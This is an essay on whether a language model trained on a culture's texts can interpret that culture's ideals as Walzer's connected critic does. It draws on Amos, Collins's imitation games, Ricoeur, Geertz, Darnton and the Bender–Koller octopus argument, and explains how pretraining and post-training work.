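# Whether training on a culture's texts gives a language model interpretive access to its ideals

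## Connected criticism and how a language model learns

Social critics argue that a society's conduct falls short of a standard, and philosophers have long disagreed about where that standard should come from. Detached critics take it from principles that do not depend on the society's own traditions. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, a set of lectures he gave at Harvard in November 1985, that the best critics are members of the society who interpret ideals they already share with the people they criticize and who care how their common life turns out. Walzer calls them connected critics.

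Large language models fit awkwardly into this scheme. A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting an enormous body of existing writing, called its corpus. A leading model's corpus includes scriptures, law codes, sermons, novels and arguments from most of the traditions that have left a written record, far more than any member of those traditions could read in a lifetime, but the model has not lived in any of them. People disagree about whether training on these texts gives a model interpretive access, the ability to read a tradition's ideals well enough to argue from them in ways its members can recognize. Some hold that a culture's texts are enough. Others hold that understanding requires taking part in the life the texts come from, and others that a model trained on text from everywhere can only be a detached critic. Judging between these views requires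 knowing fairly exactly what Walzer asks of a critic and what a model gets from its training.

### Where a moral standard comes from

Walzer describes three paths in moral philosophy. A thinker on the path of discovery finds an existing moral law. Moses does this when he brings the commandments down from the mountain, and a secular philosopher does it by stepping back from his own interests and loyalties until he sees, or believes he sees, truths that hold for anyone. Philosophers on the path of invention have no such law to find, so they design a procedure that will produce one. In the best-known procedure, John Rawls's, people choose principles of justice without knowing their own talents, interests or place in society. An interpreter, on the third path, starts from the morality people already have and works out what it means, much as a judge works out what a mass of conflicting laws and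 precedents requires.

Walzer prefers interpretation partly because he thinks discovery yields less than it is supposed to. The philosopher Thomas Nagel reasons, from "no particular point of view", to the principle that we should not be indifferent to the suffering of others. Walzer accepts the principle but remarks that he already knew it. The principle is also thin, since it requires much less than "Love thy neighbor as thyself". A sane person can wonder why he should love his neighbor that much, and to answer him we have to examine what some particular people have meant by love and by neighbor. On this account, people who argue about the right thing to do end up arguing about the right thing for *us* to do. A dispute about fair hiring becomes a dispute about what a career is, which talents ought to count, and whether equal opportunity is a right. In a society where children inherit their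 parents' occupations, the slogan of a career open to talents might not make sense. Shared meanings are the understandings of such terms that members of a society argue from, even when they disagree about what follows.

Virtually every human society prohibits murder, deception, betrayal and gross cruelty. Walzer calls these prohibitions a minimal code. A homeless stranger could work them out by himself, but he could not live by them, because they supply only a framework. He also could not deduce a whole moral culture from them, because what counts as murder or betrayal already depends on local meanings.

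Walzer argues in the lectures that a critic can condemn his society by interpreting the morality it already has, because its members always fall short of their own standards. People want to justify themselves to God or to one another, so they set standards that others can accept, and then they fail to meet them. Those standards are found in legal and religious texts, moral tales, epic poems, codes of behavior and rituals. Members can interpret them apologetically, to justify the society's practices, or critically, to condemn those practices. Walzer gives the example of equality, which among French revolutionaries meant equality before the law and open careers. But the word had larger meanings, or it would not have been so useful, and later radicals used those meanings to criticize the capitalist practices that equality had once served to defend. He says workers can be wrong about how wide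 the gap in incomes is, but it is hard to see how they could be wrong about what equality is worth in their own lives. The critic offers them "renderings of a common idea", and they judge whether a rendering is true to that idea.

Walzer makes the members of a moral culture the judges of how it is interpreted. He thinks they must be able to recognize themselves in an interpretation for it to succeed, though they may refuse at first and their recognition doesn't guarantee success. He doesn't mean that the critic should poll them. He thinks the best reading of a morality, like the best reading of a poem, is not the sum of everybody's responses and may be one that nobody has yet given.

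### Opposition without detachment

The connected critic argues with his fellows from principles they hold. He may have studied abroad and come home with foreign ideas, but he ties them to the local culture before he uses them. Gandhi in India and Orwell in Britain are among Walzer's examples. Walzer holds that criticism depends mostly on opposition, rather than on the detachment critics are usually thought to need. The critic takes sides in a conflict and sets himself against the prevailing powers. He must keep his distance from authority, but a small distance is enough.

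John Locke shows that this can be true even of a man in exile. He wrote his *Letter Concerning Toleration* in Holland, when most of England's political elite still accepted religious persecution. At the crucial point he argued from the Protestant idea of salvation, rather than from the folly of religious war as a complete outsider might see it. He argued that only faith and inward sincerity win acceptance with God, and that force can produce neither, so persecution cannot achieve the purpose its defenders claim for it. Protestant readers who wanted to go on persecuting then had to explain what they meant by salvation.

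*Michael Walzer and the Critical Connection* (1994), an article in the *Journal of Religious Ethics*, asks whether Walzer relies too heavily on this kind of criticism from within. Walzer accepts that someone who relies on newly discovered principles is still a critic. He objects mainly to the politics that tends to follow, since people who cannot persuade in terms their hearers understand are tempted to manipulate or compel them. He also admits that a small and beleaguered community may offer its critics little to work with, so a critic of the Amish might have to appeal to Protestantism at large or to American liberalism.

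### Amos at Beth-El and Jonah in Nineveh

The fullest case in the lectures is Amos, who prophesied in the kingdom of Israel in the eighth century BC. One of his charges is that people lie down beside every altar "upon clothes taken in pledge" (Amos 2:8). This is puzzling to a modern reader, because a pledge is security for a loan and lenders have always held such goods. The charge depends on a law in Exodus (22:26–27) that a lender who takes his neighbor's garment as security must return it by sundown, because the man has nothing else to sleep in. Anyone who knows that law understands at once that Amos is accusing lenders of keeping garments they had to return and lying on them at worship.

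Amos neither quotes the law nor explains it. Walzer infers from this that Amos's listeners already knew it, either by word of mouth or, as he thinks likely, from a written text. This is indirect evidence, since it relies on the form of a verse to show what a crowd knew, but it is hard to see what effect the verse could have had on people who didn't know the law. It would have little effect on most other audiences. Walzer points out that other societies have different ideas about pawned goods, and that these are not obviously unjust.

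Amos was a critic because he did more than remind people of a rule. The society he spoke to had changed, and archaeologists have found that the simple, uniform houses of earlier centuries had given way to luxurious dwellings and hovels. The tradition's main story of oppression was about slavery in Egypt, and the Exodus word for it, *lahatz*, means to press down or coerce. Amos mostly uses another word, *ashok*, which covers exploiting, extorting and defrauding. Walzer reads this change of vocabulary as extending the old idea to a new experience, in which the poor suffered more from creditors and grain merchants than from any Pharaoh. Amos invites his listeners to see the debtor in their own market as they see the Israelite slave in Egypt.

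Amos also reorders the tradition's values. The merchants he condemns keep the Sabbath scrupulously but can hardly wait for it to end, so they can go back to selling grain by false measures (8:4–6). From such cases Amos concludes that the laws against oppression outrank the laws of the Sabbath. The tradition gives him grounds for this, because one stated purpose of the Sabbath was to let servants rest as well as their masters (Deuteronomy 5:14). Amaziah, the priest at the shrine of Beth-El, could have ranked worship and sacrifice highest and cited texts in support. In the book he appeals only to reasons of state, and Walzer takes his silence on religion as a kind of admission that Amos had the better account. This is weak evidence, because the only record of the exchange is the book that carries Amos's name. Walzer's stronger evidence is that Amos argues from materials both men had.

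Walther Zimmerli, a biblical scholar, disputed that prophets like Amos were interpreting their tradition, holding that their proclamation shattered it and left it an empty shell. Walzer answers that the prophets' judgment would then be arbitrary, whereas Amos holds Israel to standards that it knew or was supposed to know. The answer seems right about the pledge and the Sabbath, but it leaves open how far a critic can reorder a tradition before its members stop regarding the result as theirs, and no rule settles that in advance.

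In the biblical tale of Jonah, by contrast, God sends him to Nineveh, a foreign city, where his entire prophecy is a single sentence announcing that the city will fall in forty days. He knows nothing of Nineveh's gods, laws or history, so he has nothing to remind its people of. They still repent of "violence", and Walzer takes this to be a wrong that the minimal code covers and that any city can recognize without help from its own traditions. The same limit applies to Amos when he speaks of foreigners. He condemns Damascus, Gaza and Tyre for extreme cruelty in war, carrying off a whole population, and breaking a treaty, but he says nothing about how those peoples treat their own poor. Whether criticism is rich or thin therefore depends on the critic's relation to the people he addresses, and the same critic can offer both kinds.

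Walzer notices an irony but deliberately sets it aside: Nineveh repented, and none of Israel's own prophets could report a similar success. One tale proves little about what moves people, but it is a useful warning against measuring interpretation by results, because a one-line threat may change behavior more than a faithful reading of anybody's ideals.

Walzer thinks an outsider can do more than Jonah did and become a social critic, but only if he gets himself inside and "enters imaginatively into local practices and arrangements". A missionary, for instance, might become naturalized in the place where he preaches. This condition depends heavily on imagination, and the lectures do not say whether a person could do the imagining from books. Walzer's own work suggests that books can take a reader part of the way. He knows about the pledge from Exodus and from commentaries, and he remarks that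 modern readers need footnotes where the first hearers needed none. Yet he doubts that distant readers would adopt the prophets' message. He thinks they are more likely to imitate the prophets' practice and become critics of their own societies.

### Five parts of interpretive access

The following list divides the connected critic's understanding into components, so that evidence about language models can be considered for one component at a time. The list is a reconstruction from Walzer's lectures, and he never makes this division himself.

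1. Knowing the tradition's stated norms and their sources. Amos knows the law of the pledge and the story of the Exodus that stands behind it.
2. Applying the norms to new cases as members would accept. He carries the idea of oppression from Egypt to the grain market.
3. Telling apologetic from critical readings, and arguing for a different ranking of the tradition's elements. He sees that Sabbath observance has become a cover for fraud, and puts justice first.
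4. Putting the criticism so that members recognize it as theirs. The garments beside the altar need no explanation in Israel.
5. Having a stake in the outcome. Amos belongs to the people whose ruin he foretells.

Parts 1 to 4 concern understanding, and part 5 concerns membership. A person might have the first four without the fifth. For example, a good historian may understand a religion without ever having believed in it. Walzer gives two reasons why Amos's membership matters. Amos knows the fundamental values of the people he criticizes, and they accept him as one of them, so he can call them back to what he says is their true path. If somebody could get the knowledge another way, only the second reason would still apply. People discount criticism from an enemy even when it is accurate, and they may discount it from a stranger too.

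Later work makes part 5 more demanding. In *Social Criticism and Social Theory*, a reply to the German philosopher Axel Honneth, Walzer says the connected critic has three virtues: courage, compassion and a good eye. Courage here means criticizing people one has a lot to do with, and he says the best critics are afraid to criticize those nearest to them but do it anyway. Compassion means feeling with a society's victims, not just knowing that it has some. Neither virtue makes much sense in someone who has nothing to lose and no ties to other people.

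The good eye is harder to place, because it concerns the facts of a society's conduct and the five parts are mostly about its ideals. It is a readiness to look at what is happening and acknowledge it, even when it contradicts one's theories. Walzer's example of its absence is the philosopher Max Horkheimer, who saw pedestrians waiting at a traffic light and took them as proof that modern people only follow orders. He failed to notice that people at traffic lights are often deep in conversation. A critic needs to know both the ideals and the facts. Someone who understood the law of the pledge perfectly but never learned that lenders were keeping the cloaks could not criticize them for it. To learn such facts, a language model depends on what other people have seen and written down.

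### How training turns text into a model

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. Both use tokens, which are short units of text, often words or pieces of words, produced by a program called a tokenizer. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes the standard training method, which compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model to reduce the discrepancy.

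The measure of discrepancy, the loss, is simple enough to write out. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and p is the probability it assigns to each token, given all the tokens before it. An old translation of the Exodus law has the lender return the garment "by the time the sun goeth down". Suppose that each word is one token. If the model gives "down" a probability of 0.9 based on the text through "goeth", that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. If it gives "down" a probability of 0.01, the token adds about 4.6. The training program works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it, and repeats this with more text. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training,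 and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a tutorial paper, explains that the formula uses logarithms because the probability of a whole passage is a product of many very small numbers, which logarithms turn into a manageable sum.

Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, repeats this exercise over the whole corpus. Developers typically use between a hundred billion and a hundred trillion tokens, according to *Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the technology for physicists. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) defines the target at each position as a distribution that puts all the probability on the token the writer actually wrote. The formula has no term for whether the sentence was true, whether the writer meant it, or whether anyone who heard it agreed.

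Learning to predict text can give a model more than shallow knowledge, because predicting text well is difficult and knowing what the text is about helps a lot. A model whose parameters somehow encode the law of the pledge can far more easily predict the next words of a commentary on Amos 2:8. *PretrainRL* (2026), a paper on reducing factual errors, claims that the training objective forces a model to take in a large amount of syntax, meaning and fact. It also warns that a model absorbs the imbalances of its corpus, including how often each fact appears. The paper is about facts, and moral ideals may behave differently. Still, the objective gives a good reason to expect part 1 of interpretive access from a model, at least for traditions with many texts, and a reason to expect trouble with rare readings.

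The objective settles less about parts 2 and 3 than people on either side tend to think. A model trained to match what people have written isn't limited to returning the majority's opinion, which would be the survey research that Walzer contrasts with interpretation, because the probabilities in the formula depend on all the preceding text. After a page of Amos the likely continuation is denunciation, and after a page of court flattery it is more flattery. To lower its loss, a model has to be able to continue both apologetic and critical readings. The loss never directly rewards picking the better of the two, or finding a good reading that nobody has written. If a model can do either, the ability came from later training or as a by-product of prediction.

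That later training is called post-training, and it turns a predictor of text into an assistant with a stable manner and values. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) divides the methods of adjusting a pretrained model into two kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of the answers they want and train the model on those. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* stresses that the model is still predicting the next token, only on chosen text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or an automatic procedure scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. Unlike pretraining, post-training can therefore reward a good argument over a merely probable one, but the result depends on who judges the argument. Amos had to satisfy the crowd at Beth-El, who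 shared his tradition, whereas the people who write the examples and set the scores need not belong to the tradition that a user asks about. A model can therefore score highly for an account of an ideal that no member of that tradition has checked.

### What training leaves out

During pretraining, the model receives texts but not the occasions on which people used them. It gets the words of Amos, with translations and centuries of footnotes, but not the crowd, the altar, or the evening on which a lender held the cloak and had to decide whether to return it. An essay from the Theopolis Institute, a Christian study center, argues that the machine "received the report without the command, and the description without the deed". It illustrates this with a lesson that Eugen Rosenstock-Huessy borrowed from Hindu grammarians, in which a father tells his son to break a twig, and the proper answer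 is to break it and report that it is broken. Children learn language by carrying out orders like this.

Taken literally, that is an overstatement, because corpora contain many commands, from recipes to drill manuals. They lack the act that comes between the command and the report. Reinforcement learning adds something a little like that act when a model follows an instruction and gets a score for the outcome. Many developers now also train on images and recordings, which preserve part of a setting, but in neither case has the model lent or borrowed anything.

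*LLMs grasp morality in concept* (2023), a philosophical paper much more favorable to language models, argues that a model already grasps morality before any post-training, provided that it faithfully represents the society its texts come from. Yet the paper concedes the same gap, because it grants that a model captures social life only so far as that life is "determinate in text". It adds that this limit matters most for small communities whose practices were never written down. The two camps therefore agree that models miss unwritten practices, but disagree about how much of a tradition's meaning is lost as a result.

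The pledge shows why that is hard to estimate from the texts alone. Amos left the law unstated because everyone present knew it, and speakers and writers tend to leave out what everyone knows. This law survives in another book, so a reader who has both can put them together. Walzer admits that other references in the prophets are still mysterious to modern readers, though they were presumably clear to the original listeners.

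## The view that a culture's texts are enough

People who think a culture's texts are enough for interpretive access think the law of the pledge is typical, in that one text leaves something unsaid and another supplies it. They claim that immersion in language can provide parts 1 to 4 of the list, from knowing a tradition's norms to criticizing its members in terms they recognize. They don't need to claim part 5, since reading about a people's ruin doesn't give anyone a share in it. Their case starts from an idea in linguistics about how much of a word's meaning shows in how people use it.

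### What a word's company reveals

The American linguist Zellig Harris argued in "Distributional Structure" (1954) that words with different meanings also occur in different surroundings. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" turn up in almost the same sentences, while "oculist" and "lawyer" often don't. The British linguist J. R. Firth put the idea this way: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." The distributional hypothesis, as linguists now call it, holds that words used in similar surroundings have similar meanings. If that is right, someone with only texts can learn a good deal about meaning by counting which words occur near each other.

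Here is an invented example. Suppose that a collection of 10,000 sentences has "cloak" in 50 of them, "pledge" in 40, and both words in 20. If the words had nothing to do with each other, chance would bring them together in about 0.2 sentences. Pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of association, compares the actual rate with the chance rate on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{cloak and pledge})}{P(\text{cloak}) \times P(\text{pledge})} = \log_2 \frac{0.002}{0.005 \times 0.004} = \log_2 100 \approx 6.6 \text{ bits}$$

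The two words occur together a hundred times as often as chance predicts. A program can compute such scores for every word. The scores for "mantle" will be similar to those for "cloak", so the program can group these words without a dictionary.

The score measures the association between cloaks and pledges but doesn't show whether a lender may keep the cloak. All 20 sentences could be orders to return it by sundown, or all 20 could be lenders' excuses for keeping it, and the score would be 6.6 bits either way. Counting sentences ignores word order, the word "not", and who is speaking, all of which a critic needs.

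A language model learns from the same kind of evidence, but it uses all the preceding text in order. Suppose that in one passage a lender has a laborer's cloak, the sun has set, the laborer has nothing else to sleep in, and the next word is "therefore". Some representation of who owes what to whom helps a great deal in predicting what follows. Over many such passages, training favors parameters that reflect which reasons people in the tradition accept from one another and what they conclude from them. This gives the view a plausible mechanism for part 2, applying norms to new cases, as well as for part 1. Firth, however, thought a full account of meaning also had to describe the situations in which people speak.

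### Learning a practice from its talk

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, reached a similar position through fieldwork among physicists and a long argument about computers. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had claimed in 1967 that computers could not be intelligent without bodies, because people understand the world by acting in it. Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of a form of life seems to support Dreyfus. A form of life is the shared activities and reactions within which a group's words have their use. The philosopher Peter Winch gave the example of germs, a concept that makes sense only together with the scrubbing surgeons do before an operation. Without the concept, the scrubbing looks like an empty ritual. One might conclude that a person has to take part in the scrubbing to understand germs.

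Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, reject that conclusion with what they call the separation principle. A group needs both language and practice, since there would be no tennis talk if nobody played tennis. But they hold that an individual can acquire a complete understanding of the group's form of life from its language alone. Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it, and Dreyfus explained this by the lion's body, because its knees don't bend the right way for chairs. Collins answers that the obstacle is that lions live among other lions. A cub that could converse and grew up among people would learn to recognize chairs as it learned to talk, however its knees bent.

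Collins and Evans use "understanding" to mean what a person can show in conversation. Interactional expertise is their term for fluency in a group's talk, gained by immersion in its language without taking part in its practices. Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, places it between knowledge that people can write out as propositions and bodily skill, such as riding a bicycle, which nobody learns just by talking about it. Parts 1 to 4 require roughly this kind of knowledge, in that Amos had to understand lending but didn't have to be a lender.

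Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, explains how talk can convey so much by saying that language "contains" practice. The distinctions that practitioners draw become part of their shared vocabulary, and any fluent speaker can use them to make practical judgments. Managers of large scientific projects depend on this, because they direct specialists whose work they could not do themselves. Collins adds that learners also pick up a lot from how a group's words relate to its silences. Walzer learned something from Amos's silence about the pledge, and someone who has read enough of a tradition can learn from many of its other silences.

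The best-known individual in this argument is Madeleine, a woman the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in 1985. She had been blind and severely disabled from birth and could do almost nothing for herself, but she had become completely fluent through conversation. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat cited her against Dreyfus, and Collins agreed with Lenat. Critics replied that Madeleine still had a body with a front and a back. Two of them, Ribeiro and Lima, pointed out that other people fed, washed and carried her, and that she was a daughter and a friend. Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, accept this for the sake of argument, but ask how she came to understand other people's lives, which included so much that she had never done, if not through talk.

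Madeleine's case proves less than Lenat hoped. It shows that conversation can take a person from a little experience to an understanding of much that she has never experienced, but not that it can do so for someone who starts with no experience. Collins later conceded that Madeleine had a human brain, which evolved in creatures with human bodies, and that a computer doesn't start with that advantage. Collins and Evans also warn that Sacks is an unreliable source on this question, because he wrote about Madeleine for a different purpose.

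They nevertheless propose that, in principle, someone with only interactional expertise can be indistinguishable from a full practitioner in any test that involves language alone. They call this the strong interactional hypothesis and offer it as a bold conjecture, meant to provoke experiments that might refute it.

### Passing as a member

The experiments are imitation games, which Collins and Evans adapted from Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge who belongs to a group sends written questions to two hidden people. One also belongs to the group and answers naturally, and the other pretends to belong. If the pretender has learned enough from the group's talk, the judge should do no better than chance at telling the two apart.

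Color-blind people grow up constantly hearing other people talk about color, so the theory predicts that they will pass as people with normal color vision. People with normal vision hear far less from the color-blind, so they should fail to pass as color-blind. *Experiments with interactional expertise*, a 2006 paper by Collins, Ribeiro and others, tested this and ran a similar comparison with people who have perfect pitch. Judges could not distinguish pretenders who were well socialized in a group's language from its full members, but they could pick out pretenders who were not.

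Blindness looked like a harder case, since people blind from a very early age have no visual experience to draw on. Collins and Evans say they did not really believe their own hypothesis when they started these games and hoped to find where it failed, but to their surprise they did not. Blind people passed as sighted much better than sighted people passed as blind. They attribute the difference to exposure, because blind people spend their lives among people who talk as the sighted do, while most sighted people rarely hear blind people discuss being blind. This asymmetry is the most useful result for the view that language is enough, because success depended on how much of a group's talk the pretenders had heard, even when they had never had the experience the talk was about.

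Ribeiro and Lima object that the games measure the skill of the judges as much as that of the pretenders. For example, color-blind judges know that other people wrongly think they read traffic lights by position, so they can expose a pretender by asking about traffic lights. Judges with normal vision have no such question ready. Collins and Evans accept that judges affect the outcome, but reply that the color-blind judges' knowledge of what other people believe is itself interactional expertise, and that a color-blind pretender still has to give convincing answers about color. The reply is fair, but a passing score still depends partly on whether the judge knows what to ask.

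In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) also point out that the analysis of the blind and sighted games treated all the results as independent, although some participants took more than one role. They designed a version in which blind and sighted people described their thoughts while crossing a street, once truthfully and once pretending to belong to the other group. Other people, who could not ask questions, then judged the transcripts one at a time. The results also support the claim that people can acquire a group's tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words, by immersion in that group.

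Collins was the subject of the most closely documented game. Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, recounts that he began interviewing gravitational-wave physicists in 1972 and, from the mid-1990s, went to nearly all of their conferences and workshops for about ten years. He could discuss their physics over dinner, but he could not do a calculation or help build a detector. In the game, a physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist both answered. Nine more physicists read the two sets of answers, knowing that one was his. Seven could not tell which, and two decided that Collins was the physicist. The conditions helped him. Collins and Evans acknowledge that the rules excluded mathematical and personal questions, and that the organizers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style.

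He repeated the exercise in 2015 with eight new questions and more participants, after years of much less contact with the field. Markers scored each answer from 1 to 4, for a maximum total of 32.

| Who answered | Marks from gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from social scientists unfamiliar with the field |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Other physicists in the same department | 19 | 17 |
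| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The specialists placed Collins close to their own colleagues and well above everybody else, whereas the outsiders gave all four groups nearly the same marks. Walzer makes members the judges of an interpretation, and the table shows a practical reason for doing so, since people who don't know a tradition are poorly placed to judge whether anyone else, human or machine, understands it.

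The third row gives less support to the view that reading is enough. The most successful of those physicists said he had relied on seminars, papers he had read for review committees, and popular science articles. His group averaged 2.4 points per answer, where 2 points meant "unconvincing". The group was only three people who had followed a neighboring field in passing, so the result doesn't show what someone could learn by reading all of that field's literature. But it suggests that a moderate amount of reading can leave even a trained scientist well short of fluency.

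Answering questions also falls well short of the criticism that part 3 requires. The best evidence here is an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build gravitational-wave detectors four kilometers long. Collins defended a dissenting scientist's view that the team needed more research on noise, meaning disturbances that could hide a signal. Barish replied that a 40-meter prototype had already brought noise down to the required level and that the greater length would provide the remaining improvement. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique for getting more light into the instrument, which the large detectors would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that a new configuration could bring new noise, but he dismissed such noise as technical rather than fundamental.

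In this exchange Collins used the physicists' own standards to press a doubt that their leader, Barish, had set aside, in terms Barish had to answer. Though Collins had never practiced their craft, he was doing something very like connected criticism. But he wrote afterwards that he was not really contradicting Barish, "because nothing turns on what I think". Barish, unlike Collins, had to live with the decision. *Interactional Imogen* also separates knowledge from standing. Its example is an honest white woman who spends long enough in a Black community to understand it fully and becomes its political representative. Collins argues that nothing about knowledge rules this out, though he grants that it may not be politically safe. On his account a person can have parts 1 to 4 without part 5.

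### Live talk and written records

Collins and Evans attach conditions that limit what anyone can infer about a language model. They say readers should take their word "language" to mean something like "linguistic practice", the talk of people who are engaged with one another, which is full of unstated knowledge. They do not count classroom instruction in a science, or a strong interest fed by newspapers, as immersion in it. Collins has also denied that computers can be socialised in this way, though he has more recently left open whether someone might build one that can be.

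The fluency also fades. One question in 2015 asked why a planned detector would be underground, and Collins was sure the physicists had it wrong. He thought the main reason was to escape small changes in gravity caused by moving air. That had been the accepted account ten years earlier, but the physicists had since concluded that tiny seismic ripples in the ground mattered more, and he had missed the change. A model would go out of date in the same way after its training ended. Developers can fix this by training it on newer texts, much as Collins says he could have caught up with a short conversation.

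Collins found another loss harder to repair. In 1996 Joseph Weber, who had claimed decades earlier to have detected gravitational waves, published a paper linking his old results to bursts of gamma rays. When Collins asked physicists about the paper, he found that he was the only one who had read it. Weber's reputation had fallen so far that physicists did not think it worth opening. To an outsider the paper looks like a contender for a Nobel Prize, and almost twenty years later it still passed a physics archive's automatic screening. To judge it correctly, a reader had to know what physicists thought of Weber, which could not be learned from the paper.

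This difficulty arises in every written tradition, because a crank's commentary may look as learned as a classic, and a reader has to know which of them members took seriously. Texts preserve some of that judgment, since people copy, cite and argue with the works they respect, so a corpus of the whole literature holds clues that no single document does. Contempt leaves fewer traces, because a community seldom records that it is ignoring a book. Collins had similar trouble with the physicists' emails in 2015. He knew roughly 20 of the 45 senders, where a few years before he would have known about 40, and he often could not tell how seriously to take a remark. He concluded that the meaning of writing "rests on a raft of previous social interactions".

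There may also be no talk to learn from. Collins suggests that soldiers seldom describe the worst of war to people who have not fought, and that much of the public language about war is jingoistic. If so, a person could listen to it for years and still misunderstand war. This matters especially for social criticism, because people who suffer from a practice may have little opportunity to speak about it, while those who gain from it may speak often.

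None of these points shows that texts are insufficient. But the participants in the imitation games had learned from years of conversation, in which other people answered them, corrected them and laughed at their mistakes. A corpus records conversations between other people. Since no participant had learned from such a record alone, the games don't show whether a very large one can replace taking part in conversation.

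### Reading the dead

Scholars in the humanities have more experience working from records alone. In "The Model of the Text" (1971), the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur gave a general account of why this can work. People in conversation can point to things around them and clear up misunderstandings as they arise. Writing preserves what they said but separates it from that situation. The text's meaning no longer coincides with what its author had in mind, and its audience is now anyone who can read. Ricoeur sees this as a gain as well as a loss, because the text can open up a world for readers who never shared its author's surroundings. He still holds that some readings are more probable than others. Readers guess at the meaning of the whole and then defend their guess against rival readings, much as lawyers argue over a statute.

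This fits Walzer's own example rather well. Neither Amos nor anyone in his audience had been a slave in Egypt. They knew the central event of their tradition from words, centuries after it was supposed to have happened, and Amos could still extend it to the grain market. Members of an old tradition have lived through only a small part of it. However, Amos had seen the grain market for himself.

In "From the Native's Point of View" (1974), the anthropologist Clifford Geertz argued that anthropologists can understand other people without a special gift for sharing their feelings. He wrote it after Bronisław Malinowski's private diary had embarrassed the profession. Malinowski had been the model of the sympathetic fieldworker, but the diary revealed how harshly he had thought of some of the people he lived among. Geertz held that anthropologists can study the words, images, institutions and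 behavior through which people present themselves to one another. He had done this in Java, Bali and Morocco, working back and forth between particular details and the whole way of life that gave them sense. He compared success to grasping a proverb or seeing a joke, and thought it had little to do with achieving communion. If he is right, a lack of shared feeling does not prevent the first four parts of interpretive access. But Geertz was there in person, and much of what he interpreted was not written down until he wrote it.

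Historians can't observe the dead societies they study. In *The Great Cat Massacre* (1984), Robert Darnton tried to explain a joke from a Paris printing shop of the 1730s, in which apprentices staged a trial of the neighborhood cats and hanged them. One of the workers later wrote that they found this hilarious, but most modern readers do not. Darnton used other documents on carnival, witchcraft, and resentment of masters to show what cats meant to such people and why killing the mistress's favorite was a good way to insult her husband. The historian Roger Chartier objected that the story was a literary composition and that Darnton had treated it too much like a field report. No apprentice was alive to settle the matter, but the two historians could still argue about it productively because the documents made some readings harder to defend than others.

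This is the strongest evidence that a person can interpret a society's meanings from its texts. Much of what modern people know about Amos's Israel depends on such work. But it is clearly limited as evidence about machines, because historians bring their own experience of life to the documents. Darnton had never worked in an eighteenth-century shop, but he presumably knew what it was to have a boss and to laugh at a joke. A period model, one pretrained only on texts written before a chosen date, would have the historian's documents but no such experience to compare them with.

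### The octopus and the word "equality"

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020) that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning at all. They define meaning as the relation between a linguistic expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. A text contains only the expressions, which they call form.

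Bender and Koller ask us to imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting how one person will reply to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. It handles small talk well, and when the remaining islander describes a new coconut catapult and asks for comments, it may pass as human by offering praise. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus cannot help her because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

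The bear example shows something important about physical advice, but the octopus has an unusually poor corpus. Two people's messages would include very little about bears, whereas a large corpus contains hunting manuals, accounts of accidents and arguments about what to do. Bender and Koller would reply that a larger corpus still contains only form. The disagreement is therefore about what meaning is, and two well-known replies challenge their definition on different grounds.

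Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in "Meaning without reference in large language models" (2022), argue that much of a word's meaning is its conceptual role, or how the concept it expresses relates to other concepts in thought. People use many words meaningfully even though those words refer to nothing. A model that has learned how concepts relate to one another may therefore have captured an important part of meaning without any contact with objects.

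This reply seems well suited to ideals. Nobody can point to equality, so people explain it by saying what violates it, what it excuses, and what follows if a society takes it seriously, and they have written about all of this at length. If conceptual role is most of what "equality" means, a model can learn most of its meaning from text. But part of the word's role lies in how people act on it, as when somebody compares two pay slips and decides to complain, and text only describes such actions. The word also has more than one role, as it had for Walzer's French revolutionaries and the radicals who came after them. A model can learn both patterns of use and still have no grounds for saying which is the better account of the common idea. The reply therefore supports parts 1 and 2 and the half of part 3 that consists in telling readings apart, but it gives less support to the ability to rank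 them.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen's "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" (2024) draws instead on a tradition in the philosophy of language that ties a word's reference to its history in a community. Hilary Putnam, one of the tradition's founders, admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart. The text used to train a model also has a history, since people produced it while talking about actual things. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words might therefore refer to those things, even if the model could never identify one. In that case, the octopus could talk about bears.

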